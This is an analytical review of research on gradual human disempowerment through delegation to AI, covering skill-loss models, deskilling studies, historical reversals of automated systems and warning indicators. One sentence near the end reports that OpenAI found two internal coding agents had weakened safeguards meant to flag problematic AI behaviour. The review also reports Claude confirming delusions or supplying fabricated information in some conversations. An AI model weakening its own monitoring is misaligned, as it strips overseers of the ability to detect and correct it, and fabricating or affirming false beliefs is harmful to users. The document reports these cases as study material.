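*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, simulates a similar loop in a population of 100 people over 200 steps. They start with a skill of about 0.8 and initially delegate about 10% of tasks. At each step, a person either works and gains skill or delegates and loses some. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate a lot. Small random shocks affect both skill and habits, and AI is unavailable in 5% of the steps. The authors ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 levels of AI capability, measured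 relative to an expert human.

Average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as relative AI capability is below 0.80. It falls to 0.594 when AI capability is 0.85, to 0.162 at 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. Each of the last two increases in AI capability cuts human capability by nearly three-quarters.

The authors also simulated rules that make people do a share of their tasks without AI. With AI capability at 0.90, average human capability ended up as follows:

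| Tasks that people must do without AI | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Mandatory practice of 20% nearly doubles the capability people have left, but they still lose more than half of the roughly 0.8 they started with. The paper's numbers therefore don't support its conclusion that this much practice preserves most human capability. Only the 40% rule keeps capability above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. Capability rises gradually with more practice, and there is no amount at which it suddenly returns.

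Breakdowns have a similar effect, because they force people to practise. In a separate set of simulations at the same level of AI capability, people whose AI never failed ended up at 0.127, and people who lost access in a quarter of the steps ended up at 0.346.

### How well the threshold holds up

The simulated curve is steepest at an AI capability of 0.85, but in the underlying equations, full skill and no skill are both stable at every capability level below 1. Which one a population reaches depends on where it starts and on chance. The authors attribute the collapse near 0.85 to random shocks that push people over the boundary between the two.

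The result depends heavily on where people start. In a supplementary analysis, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2% of tasks stay close to full skill until AI capability reaches 1. The 0.85 figure applies to people who begin with somewhat less skill and delegate somewhat more, under one set of assumptions about learning and forgetting. Changing those assumptions moved the steepest point to between about 0.82 and 0.92.

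An average of 0.594 could mean that everyone has lost some skill, or that some people have lost nearly all of it and others almost none. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), another population model, separates these possibilities. In it, people who keep working without AI keep practising, so unaided work still goes well for them even when average skill is falling. This partly protects unaided work and weakens the feedback that produces two stable outcomes. A society could then split into a skilled group and a dependent one, instead of everyone becoming locked in to AI.

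#### School scores

The main empirical test in *The enrichment paradox* uses scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. The paper fits its model to the seven rounds of the exam in that period, using the spread of smartphones and mobile internet as a stand-in for delegation.

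The model accounts for 92% of the variation in the scores, compared with 88% for a smooth logistic decline. Their values on the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, differ by 1.7, and statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as too small to choose between models. When fitted to 102 scores from 15 countries, the model did better than simpler alternatives that needed many more parameters. But the pandemic, new curricula and changes in the student population could all have affected scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish a cause.

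A more basic problem is that these fits leave out the feedback between skill and reliance. They take the spread of technology from outside data instead of letting it respond to students' skills, so they test only the equation for learning and forgetting. Without the feedback, the model no longer has two outcomes with a boundary between them, so even a perfect fit would not have shown whether there is a threshold. The scores also end in 2022, before most students had used a capable AI system.

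#### GPT-4

Real AI systems can be compared with the threshold by dividing their scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averages 0.86 and so passes the threshold. A lower estimate of its law exam result would reduce that average to 0.83, but GPT-4.1, from April 2025, reaches 0.96. In the simulation, AI at that level leaves people with less than 5% of full capability.

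Nothing like that has happened. This may be because test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work, as the paper acknowledges, or because a collapse takes time. But a step in the simulation could stand for a week or a year, so it is hard to say how many years without a collapse would count against the model. The paper says that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and that current evidence does not support the model's predictions about thresholds, which seems right.

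### What the studies of lost skill found

Both models assume that skill decays when people stop using it. The studies behind this assumption mix two effects. People may lose a skill they had, or they may fail to learn one because AI did the exercises for them.

The best-known student experiment is about failing to acquire a skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a version of GPT-4 that worked like an ordinary chatbot, and a third with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

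The ordinary chatbot improved the students' practice work, but when they later worked without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. That figure comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. The chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this harm. *The enrichment paradox* uses the 17% to estimate how fast people forget, but the students were still learning the material, so the figure mostly measures what they didn't learn.

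Newer experiments have found similar effects over shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people fraction problems and randomly assigned 191 of them an AI assistant that would supply solutions on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People who had used AI did worse and were less persistent. They can hardly have forgotten fractions within one session, so a likelier explanation than lost skill is that they had become less willing to make an effort.

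In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help in the second. In the third phase, without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the slower group may have included more people who already found the puzzles harder.

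Other results are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which programmers given AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without it. It also describes an older study that found no drop in skill after people stopped using AI. It concludes that the recent experiments with students and programmers don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

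#### Doctors who already had the skill

The evidence that experienced workers lose skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Doctors then used it in some examinations and worked without it in others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

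*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the many criticisms of the study. The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, the patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination also did not fall significantly, which the critics find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

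Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause. The later group also had a larger share of men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, and this should have raised the detection rate. Other differences between the two periods could still explain the fall, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

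A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI.

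The trial doesn't settle the matter, because its estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also didn't significantly change these doctors' results while they used it, so they had little reason to start relying on it. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people in that position would keep their skill anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and found that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is. In the models, this is uncertainty about Δ. If Δ were zero, people who delegated would learn more slowly but would never lose the skill they had, and the low-skill outcome would disappear. The studies of students can't rule out a Δ of zero, and the Polish study is evidence against it only if its critics are wrong.

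### How to test for recovery

The Polish study examined doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI for other examinations, and the Norwegian study did so after doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. Their own trial can't show this, because it didn't measure how well the doctors worked unaided during the AI phase. The doctors' skill may have fallen and then recovered, or it may never have fallen.

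A better study would measure how well people work without AI before they start using it, regularly while they use it, and for months after they stop. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have had it for different lengths of time. Researchers could also plant errors in the work to see who finds them, and randomly assign some teams extra training to see whether it makes up for lost practice. If unaided performance stayed stable even though people practised less, the loss of skill assumed in the models would probably be weak for that task.

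A decline alone would not show that there are two stable outcomes. To test for them, researchers could assign people of equal skill to light or heavy use of AI for a few months, then give everyone the same free access. The two groups should gradually become alike again if there is one stable outcome, but move further apart if there are two and the groups begin free access on opposite sides of the boundary. Huang and Vishnoi add that a better AI system should lower the boundary, and that it would count against their explanation if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

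Researchers also need to distinguish people who can't recover their skill from people who choose not to. They could take AI away, pay people to practise, and then offer AI again. If skill doesn't return, the loss may be permanent. If skill returns but people soon go back to delegating everything, the problem is the incentive to delegate. A point of no return requires something closer to the first result, since in the second case an employer or a government could still reverse the loss.

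*The enrichment paradox* predicts that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. Its calculations don't support this. For the same low capacity to relearn, it gives a recovery time of about 78 units in one place and 2,000 in another. Solving its equation for skill gives about 92 units to get from nothing to half of full capability, which is less than half the length of the simulation in which the people lost their skill. The figure of 2,000 seems to come from assuming that relearning stays as slow as it is at the very beginning, but in the equation it speeds up as skill returns.

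The paper is more convincing about what determines the speed of recovery. People relearn faster where training programmes, written instructions and apprenticeships have survived. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, a high capacity to relearn cuts the recovery time from 78 units to 28.

### Why skill is not yet influence

A person can have influence over a task without any skill at it. Most citizens have never been able to audit a company, but they can still influence how companies pay tax because they elect governments that employ auditors. A person can also keep their skill and lose their influence. If a ministry makes an AI system's decision final, a caseworker there can be as skilled as ever and have no say in it.

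*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation to include transferring authority and responsibility as well as tasks. The share p in Huang and Vishnoi's model counts only tasks. If a ministry returned half of its routine letters to human staff but began letting AI decide all appeals, p might fall while people lost influence.

Average skill is also a poor guide to what a society can do. If 95% of people forgot how to read a balance sheet but the tax office kept its auditors, the government could still check companies' accounts. A population that splits into a skilled minority and a dependent majority might therefore still be able to take decisions back from AI, although the majority would have to trust the minority to do this for them.

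People's skill affects their influence most directly when they have to check what AI does. A reviewer who can no longer do the task will miss more of the AI system's mistakes. The office may then think the system is better than it is and delegate more. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner who overestimates AI behaves as if AI had improved, so a smaller share of delegation is enough to cross the boundary. An institution could get caught in the same loop, even if each person in it acted sensibly on the evidence available. That depends on whether someone outside the loop, such as a court, an auditor or an opposition party, can find the mistakes and make the office hire better reviewers.

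## Whether societies can take delegated power back

An employer can order its staff to work without AI until their skills return, but a society has nobody above it to give such an order. To take a function back, it must rely on its own correction capacity, which is its ability to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. If that capacity falls far enough, delegation can become irreversible even while the law still permits a reversal.

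### Legal and practical reversibility

Delegation is legally reversible if somebody has the authority to end it. It is practically reversible if people could also resume the work within a time and at a cost they would accept. It is irreversible if no realistic effort would restore human control, regardless of who has the legal authority to end it.

Governments and companies have already tried to take functions back from automated systems, though these were much simpler than today's AI. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades, on which university places depend. When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested, and on 17 August the government let them have their teachers' grades instead. It could do this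 in four days because schools had already submitted a grade for every student.

People noticed a problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme within months of its start, but it took almost three years to make the government act. From 2016, software spread welfare recipients' annual earnings evenly over the year to identify people who had claimed too much. Anyone with irregular work could appear to owe money, and officials no longer investigated each case before demanding repayment. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals found the method unlawful, but the government neither appealed nor stopped. It gave up the method only in November 2019, shortly before conceding a case in the Federal Court, and later agreed to refund more than A$700 million.

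The UK Post Office has had even less success replacing Horizon, the accounting system it introduced in 1999. Prosecutors used Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people who ran local branches, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025. No law required it to, but thousands of branches needed an accounting system every day, and the replacement was years late.

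These cases can't show how often reversal succeeds, because failures that were never exposed aren't on record. But in all three, the authorities were legally free to stop, so legal authority doesn't explain why one reversal took four days and another has taken decades. Ofqual's model had a ready replacement and many angry families opposing it, while Horizon had no replacement, and for years its victims were scattered and few people believed them.

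### Disempowerment spirals

In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's ability to notice it, coordinate against it and act on it, which allows the threat to grow and weaken that ability further. A criminal gang can gradually take over a city this way without defeating the police in a fight. It intimidates witnesses, so the police learn less about its crimes. Its reputation stops shopkeepers from joining forces against it, and the officers it bribes warn it before raids.

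Delegation to AI could damage the same three abilities. Reviewers who are out of practice miss an AI system's mistakes. People who get their news from different AI systems may not agree that anything is wrong. A ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers can't take the work back, even if everyone wants it to. Since a correction needs all three abilities, moderate losses in each can combine into a large one. If a society has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step (noticing a problem in time, then agreeing what to do, then carrying it out), it corrects the problem about 51% of the time. If each chance falls to 50%, it succeeds about 13% of the time.

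The critical threshold in a spiral usually comes well before total loss. Suppose an AI system in a tax office makes 10 serious errors a week, and the staff can correct 20 a week when they have no backlog. For every 10 errors in the backlog, complaints take up enough staff time to prevent one correction a week. With a backlog of 90, the staff correct 11 errors a week and the backlog shrinks. With a backlog of 110, they correct only 9, and the backlog grows until they do nothing but answer complaints. The threshold is a backlog of 100, when the staff can still correct errors at half their original rate. If the office waited until the staff looked overwhelmed, it could recover only by borrowing auditors from elsewhere.

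A spiral can also have several thresholds. The city might lose the ability to convict the gang's leaders years before it lost the ability to hold an honest election. Each loss would weaken the city in a way it could not undo by itself, but would not destroy it.

The damage often spreads beyond the original threat. HIV weakens the immune system, and people then die of infections that would otherwise be minor. Similarly, a government that had lost most of its experienced staff might mishandle an ordinary banking crisis unrelated to AI. It therefore helps to ask what would leave a society unable to respond to problems in general, as well as which AI failures would be dangerous.

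However, many threats strengthen the response to them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States greatly expanded airport security. A spiral occurs when a threat damages the ability to respond faster than it provokes a response. This definition doesn't establish whether delegation to AI will have that effect.

### Using one system to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, the state and culture have on one another doesn't favour human interests by default. Governments can regulate companies that stop serving people, and newspapers and voters can object when governments do the same. But companies can also influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could do the same, and the resulting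 laws and attitudes would help them earn more and gain more influence.

Even a successful correction can shift the burden from one system to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every household an income. This solves the economic problem, because households can still buy what they need. But the government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, and they now depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this shifts economic leverage from citizens to the state. If a minister could suspend payments to people who protest, the policy that replaced their lost wages would threaten their political freedom.

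A state that protects people from manipulative AI-made content needs the power to decide what counts as manipulative, and it could use that power against its critics. Giving voters more direct control over the state would guard against this, but it would also let AI-made culture influence the state more, through its effect on what voters want.

This argument shows that a remedy can move the danger elsewhere, but not that people end up worse off. Relying on a well-run state for an income is better than having no income. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, yet it is still a democracy, and politicians who want to cut the dividend face angry voters. But Alaska is only a partial test, because its economy still needs workers and federal courts protect its residents' rights. If a national government no longer needed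 its people's labour, their rights would depend on its own institutions.

### A simulated loss of capacity

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo tries to put dates on such a decline. Sahoo imagines governments that let highly capable AI systems allocate public resources according to what attracts attention. Visible crises take money and staff away from prevention, and experts who could have planned ahead leave their jobs. As institutions lose human expertise, they delegate more. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values people first gave them, even as people's own values change.

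The model measures capacity as an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. Each year,

new capacity = old capacity × (1 − δD − α)

Here D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, from 0 to 1, and δ is the yearly loss from full delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8%. The further loss α, set at 9%, applies only when people leave their capacity unused. If an institution delegates every decision and its people don't use their capacity, it loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, leaving about 6% of the original after 15 years and 2% after 20.

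In the simulation, capacity becomes unrecoverable after 15 to 20 years. Two standard remedies extend this to 25 to 35 years, although one of the paper's graphs shows about 25, give or take four. One remedy is a public register where people can challenge AI decisions, and the other guarantees a minimum of attention to problems with serious consequences. Sahoo argues that these only delay the loss, because a register is useless without experts who can use it to challenge decisions. An agency might even use AI to review the challenges, in which case citizens could see a procedure working but almost never win.

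The dates depend heavily on the assumed rates of decay:

| Scenario | Loss from full delegation (δ) | Loss from disuse (α) | Years until unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Middle | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

Sahoo bases the rates on studies of subjects as different as the privatisation of British prisons, Pentagon contracting, and people's ability to correct AI systems in experiments. None of these studies followed a government that had delegated its decisions to AI for years. The sources for the loss from disuse include *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is a poor basis for estimating how fast a civil service loses its skills.

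More seriously, the equation has no term for recovery. It multiplies capacity each year by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. As long as institutions keep delegating a substantial share of decisions, capacity must eventually fall below any level chosen as unrecoverable. The equation therefore guarantees a threshold in all three scenarios, although Sahoo takes its appearance in each as a sign that the result is robust. The paper also reports that a thorough redesign of institutions would let capacity recover, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery.

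As a historical check, the paper looks at US federal spending on prevention, which by its count fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. Most of this decline happened before capable AI existed, and a budget is a poor measure of what an institution can do. The paper also wrongly gives the 2007 amount as about 86% of all federal spending, when it was closer to 5%.

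The simulation is best read as an illustration of how modest yearly losses compound if nobody repairs them. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that smooth equations can't represent revolutions or other sudden political changes. Critics of gradual scenarios expect such changes.

### The case that people will resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to more losses. Real societies also have balancing feedback, in which growing harm increases opposition, which then reduces the harm. Jedlička thinks the scenarios treat people as onlookers and leave out conflict, political mobilisation and the possibility that a trend will reverse.

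Historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830–1834, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička suggests that workers displaced by AI may be better placed to organise, since many are highly skilled professionals. If enough people believe that AI will soon take control, they may also change how governments and companies develop it long before it could. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

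Countries may also respond differently. Jedlička notes that the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, and doubts that AI will spread through all of them in the same way. A country that kept its human institutions could help others rebuild theirs, but it would have to survive the competition in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies might be in the countries whose people have the least influence.

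The criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, which they expect to weaken as AI gives states better surveillance and police. But neither account explains when resistance would succeed, so it is hard to say how likely the decline is.

Jedlička's examples don't settle the matter either. The paper concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A better example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, which the paper mentions as a protest against AI. After almost five months, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. The writers had leverage because the studios could not make their programmes without them. People whose work nobody needs could not put pressure on an employer by striking.

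The strongest evidence that people can resist therefore also supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that people have influence because others need them. Much of the disagreement is about timing. People can probably reverse a lot of delegation if they react while employers and governments still depend on them, but they may have little bargaining power left if they react only after the harm has become obvious.

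Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail. A government that suppresses a revolt may come out stronger and delay change for decades. A society could also follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from the societies that escaped.

### The backlash of November 2026

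The US elections of November 2026 are the best recent evidence on whether people will stay passive. Voters decided 41 local ballot contests about data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, and the side opposing development won 40 of them (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Ohio had 21 of these contests (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several Ohio towns banned data centres altogether, while others, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

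The backlash also reached state politics. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres in their campaigns, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity.

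It is harder to say how many votes AI changed. One Republican pollster told a webinar that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two polls probably asked different questions. A voter can think data centres are very important and still choose a candidate mainly because of prices.

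Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had strongly pro-AI records. But Republicans in Congress support data centres much more than Democrats do, so a bad year for the party would have removed many pro-AI members anyway. Hashim seems about right that AI decided few contests outside local races and ballot measures.

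The elections also bear on whether economic power turns into political power. A Republican senator from South Carolina received $4.5 million from the AI industry and still lost. But by Gage's count, political groups focused on AI spent $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side of safety or populist opposition to AI. Because the industry's opponents spent more, the loss doesn't show that the industry's money would fail against people with little money.

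Most of the anger was about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks, and little was about decisions that people had handed to AI. Conneaut's ban does not stop a bank from using a model in another state to assess a resident's loan application. Fewer data centres could make AI scarcer and more expensive, which might slow delegation, but they would not return any decision to a person. Data centres are also unusually easy to oppose because neighbours can see them and a single vote can block them, whereas customers may never find out that a lender has changed how it approves loans.

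Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar that voters were angry because they felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", not really because of any one thing that AI was doing. This is close to a complaint about lost influence, though one adviser's impression is weak evidence of what millions of voters thought.

The elections support Jedlička's claim that people will organise against AI. They are weaker evidence that people will take delegated power back, since no major institution has yet responded by withdrawing an important function from AI. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Such a law would restrict which models companies can release, but ministries, banks and courts would still have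 to decide which functions to take back and find people who could perform them.

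## Warning signs under each framing

Before a government can take functions back from AI, someone has to measure separately how much work people have handed over and whether anyone could still do it. Observers who hold the continuous framing watch the share of the work AI does and whether it is rising, while those who hold the threshold framing want to know how long people would need to take the work back, which can't be learned by counting AI decisions.

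### Levels and trends

Under the continuous framing, the relevant figures are AI's share of economic output, labour's share of income, the share of what people read and hear that AI makes, and the amount of decision-making and spending that no person reviews.

Among the warning signs, labour's share of income has the longest record. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from above 60% at the start of the century to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. This figure should matter if people have influence because others need their work. But most of the fall happened before anyone could hand a day's work to AI, and economists still argue about the causes, so the early effects of AI would be hard to detect.

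AI-generated tracks are a large share of the music Deezer receives but a tiny share of what its customers play, so the result for AI-made content depends on what one counts. There seems to be no comparable public data over time on unreviewed decisions or spending, which are the measures closest to what the continuous framing is about.

AI companies publish data on how much work their users hand over. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6%. An AI model estimated the task lengths from a 0.1% sample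 of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their requests. A single long request is enough for a user to count, and the data don't show whether users checked the results.

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, rates how much Claude decides by itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of this gap comes from people delegating more when they do the same kind of task. Writing a blog post in the chat and office products typically takes 13 rounds with Claude, while the typical Claude Code session has a single human prompt. The gap is still 0.26 points when both products run the same model, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision.

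More AI output does not always mean less human involvement. In conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in conversations about the tasks of the worst-paid ones, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. An indicator that counted only AI-written text would show this as a loss of human influence.

Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Heavy delegators were as likely as everyone else to say they were learning more with AI. Anthropic concedes that people can lose skills even while reporting that they are learning more. About 30% of the respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the results may not apply to workers in general.

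#### Research tasks at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, it measured how far agents can do its own researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Tasks that agents completed without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
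| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents' estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they gave better agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

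Under the continuous framing, the doubling within seven months is still the kind of trend to watch. It shows how much of the work agents can finish, but not who chooses the research questions or whether the researchers could go back to doing the work themselves.

All these companies are measuring their own products. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparably objective way to verify that an AI system is safe. Some aspects of delegation should be easier to check, because an outside auditor could count how often a ministry's staff overrule its AI system, but the auditor would need to trust the logs. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October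 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring influence than a count of tasks does. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone who cares about a forest might ask AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and submit a text that doesn't express their view. They would have taken part in the consultation without giving their own opinion. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

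The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and two co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. A small AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

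Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

These ratings mostly describe what could happen to a user, because a transcript rarely shows what the person values or does next. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in ways that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018%. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. They also couldn't track users across conversations, so a person who let Claude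 make one decision in each of fifty conversations might look independent in all of them.

#### The time trend

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in a different sample: more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

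The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. But the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models alone could also produce such a trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, 30 disempowering conversations would make up 5% of the total instead of 3%.

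The trend comes only from rated conversations with one company's product, so it doesn't show that AI users in general were losing influence. A sharp rise in a measured share also isn't evidence of a tipping point.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. Anyone who waits for users to complain may therefore miss the problem, or even conclude that the service is improving.

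The study also has a scale for dependence, which comes closer to measuring what matters under the threshold framing. At its lowest level, the user functions normally without AI, and at its highest, the user can't function without it. In about a quarter of the cases of moderate or severe dependence, the user had no working support from other people. This measures whether alternatives still exist, although it relies on what people wrote to a chatbot, and the study didn't test what they would do without it.

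### Slower recovery as a sign of nearness

Under the threshold framing, the warning signs are signs that recovery is getting harder. They include slower recovery from shocks, AI systems that are too essential to suspend, and failed attempts to take functions back, such as the Post Office's long effort to replace Horizon.

In the tax office whose staff correct an AI system's errors, recovery time shows how close the staff are to being unable to catch up. When the system makes 10 errors a week, they clear a backlog of 50 in about seven weeks. At 14 errors a week, they take more than four months, and at 15 they never clear it. With no backlog, the staff can correct 20 errors a week, so they keep up in all three cases and the office looks equally healthy in a quiet year.

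Scientists who study lakes and the climate look for a statistical version of this effect, which they call critical slowing down:

1. A stable system returns towards its usual state after a small disturbance.
2. As it approaches certain kinds of tipping point, the force that pulls it back weakens, and at the tipping point it vanishes.
3. Each disturbance therefore lasts longer, and each week's measurement looks more like the previous week's. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation.
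4. New disturbances add to what remains of old ones, so the measurements swing more widely and their variance rises.

A simple model makes this exact:

next week's deviation = r × this week's deviation + new shock

Here r is the share of a disturbance that remains after a week. It is also the autocorrelation from one week to the next. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the deviations is

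variance of the shocks / (1 − r²)

With a shock variance of 1, the model gives:

| r | What remains of a disturbance of 10 after four weeks | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 8.1 | 10.3 |

The attraction of the method is that an observer can see the pull weakening in everyday fluctuations, without knowing where the threshold is.

Warning signals have worked in lakes. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and co-authors reported that when they gradually added largemouth bass to a lake to change its food web, the signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. A 2017 study by Michael Pace and co-authors provided rare evidence that a warning can arrive early enough to act on. They added nutrients to a lake until its statistics crossed limits they had set in advance, and then stopped. The growing algal bloom soon declined, while a lake that kept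 receiving nutrients had a large one.

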